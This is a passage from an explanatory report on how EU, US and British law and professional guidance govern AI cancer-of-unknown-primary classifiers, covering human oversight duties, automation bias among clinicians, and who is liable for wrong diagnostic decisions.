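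Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Users must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override it. The article also calls for users to remain aware of automation bias, which it describes as "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. The experiments suggest that awareness offers only modest protection. The Pakistani doctors who were misled by faulty advice had just completed 20 hours of AI training. Article 14 does not require a team to record its own view before seeing the AI's prediction.

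Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *From model failure to system harm* cites work arguing that a clinician's presence isn't enough without the knowledge, mental space, authority and opportunity to intervene. A board with three minutes per patient may have the authority to intervene but little mental space to do so.

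The duties haven't started yet for diagnostic tests. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in regulated products such as diagnostics. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed moving diagnostics to a part of the Act where most of these duties would not apply directly. If that became law, Article 14 in its present form might never bind the makers of origin classifiers.

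### American law

How US law regulates a test depends heavily on who runs it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates test kits and software that companies sell to hospitals. It had long chosen not to regulate most laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs and runs. In 2024 it issued a rule to regulate them, but a federal court in Texas struck the rule down on 31 March 2025, and the FDA withdrew it that September.

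Laboratories that run their own classifiers are regulated mainly under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments, a US federal scheme under which Caris's laboratory is certified. The scheme checks staff, quality control and whether a test measures what it should, but it doesn't require proof that patients benefit. New York State reviews such tests more closely before laboratories can offer them to its residents.

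Software sold to doctors falls under different rules. A 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions, one of which is that doctors can independently review the basis for a recommendation rather than relying primarily on it. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on the exemption, relaxing its approach to software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

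An origin classifier would be unlikely to qualify. Another condition rules out software that analyses medical images, or patterns and signals from diagnostic instruments. That excludes models that analyse slides, and probably those that analyse sequencing data. A doctor also could not realistically review how a model produced a score from 10,000 gene measurements. The same model could be a regulated device when a company sells it to hospitals, but not undergo FDA review when a laboratory develops and runs it.

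The review condition also assumes that doctors who can inspect the reasons for a model's prediction won't rely on it too much. The Jabbour trial gives good reason to doubt this.

### The British position

Great Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 cover diagnostic software, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces them. These rules are based on older EU law and let makers of most diagnostic tests declare their own products compliant. An origin classifier would probably fall into that group, so it could face less scrutiny before sale than in the EU. Northern Ireland follows the EU's diagnostics regulation.

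Since June 2025, medical device manufacturers in Great Britain have had stronger duties to monitor products after sale and report serious incidents. These duties help only if somebody notices the incident, which is difficult in cancer of unknown primary (CUP). A national commission set up in September 2025 is advising the MHRA on how to regulate AI in healthcare.

### What professional bodies advise

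ESMO published two sets of guidance on AI in late 2025. One covers language models. For those that clinicians use, such as a chatbot that summarises a case for the board, ESMO would expect formal validation, openness about limitations and explicit human accountability. The other covers biomarkers that AI derives from material such as slides, and here ESMO asks for stronger evidence when more depends on the result. Neither specifies what score justifies treating a patient for a predicted cancer.

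In the US, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI advised hospitals in September 2025 to validate AI tools locally, monitor them and report safety problems. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes* says software should record each time a pathologist overrides it. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* recommends following up young pathologists especially, since they are the most vulnerable to over-reliance.

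### Who answers for a wrong decision?

Ordinary negligence law applies in all these places, though the details differ. The laboratory is responsible for testing the right sample, using a validated method and reporting the result with its limits. A reporting pathologist is responsible for the diagnosis they sign, and relying on the model's prediction is no defence for ignoring a stain that contradicts it. The treating doctor is responsible for the choice of treatment and for telling the patient how uncertain the diagnosis is. A hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence, and can be at fault itself if it bought an unsuitable tool or gave nobody time to check it.

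A tumour board is not normally a legal person that a patient can sue. Its members answer individually for advice within their own expertise. A record of who said what could therefore protect a radiologist who objected, but it might make other members nervous about writing anything down.

The classifier's maker may also be liable. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (EU 2024/2853) treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can presume that a product was defective if its complexity makes proof excessively difficult for the patient. In 2025, the Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability. In the US, a laboratory might argue that its test is a professional service, so product liability doesn't apply.

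No published court ruling seems to concern an origin classifier, so nobody knows whether a court would fault a doctor for following a wrong prediction with a score of 0.95, or for ignoring a correct one. Much would depend on what competent colleagues were doing at the time. Because guidelines advise against routine use, ignoring a prediction is probably easier to defend for now than following one.

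To win a claim, patients would also normally have to show that the diagnosis was wrong and that a different treatment would have helped, which is seldom possible in cancer of unknown primary (CUP). A claim would be most realistic when a treatable primary, such as a breast cancer, appears later and the records show that the team skipped a routine test because of the AI prediction.
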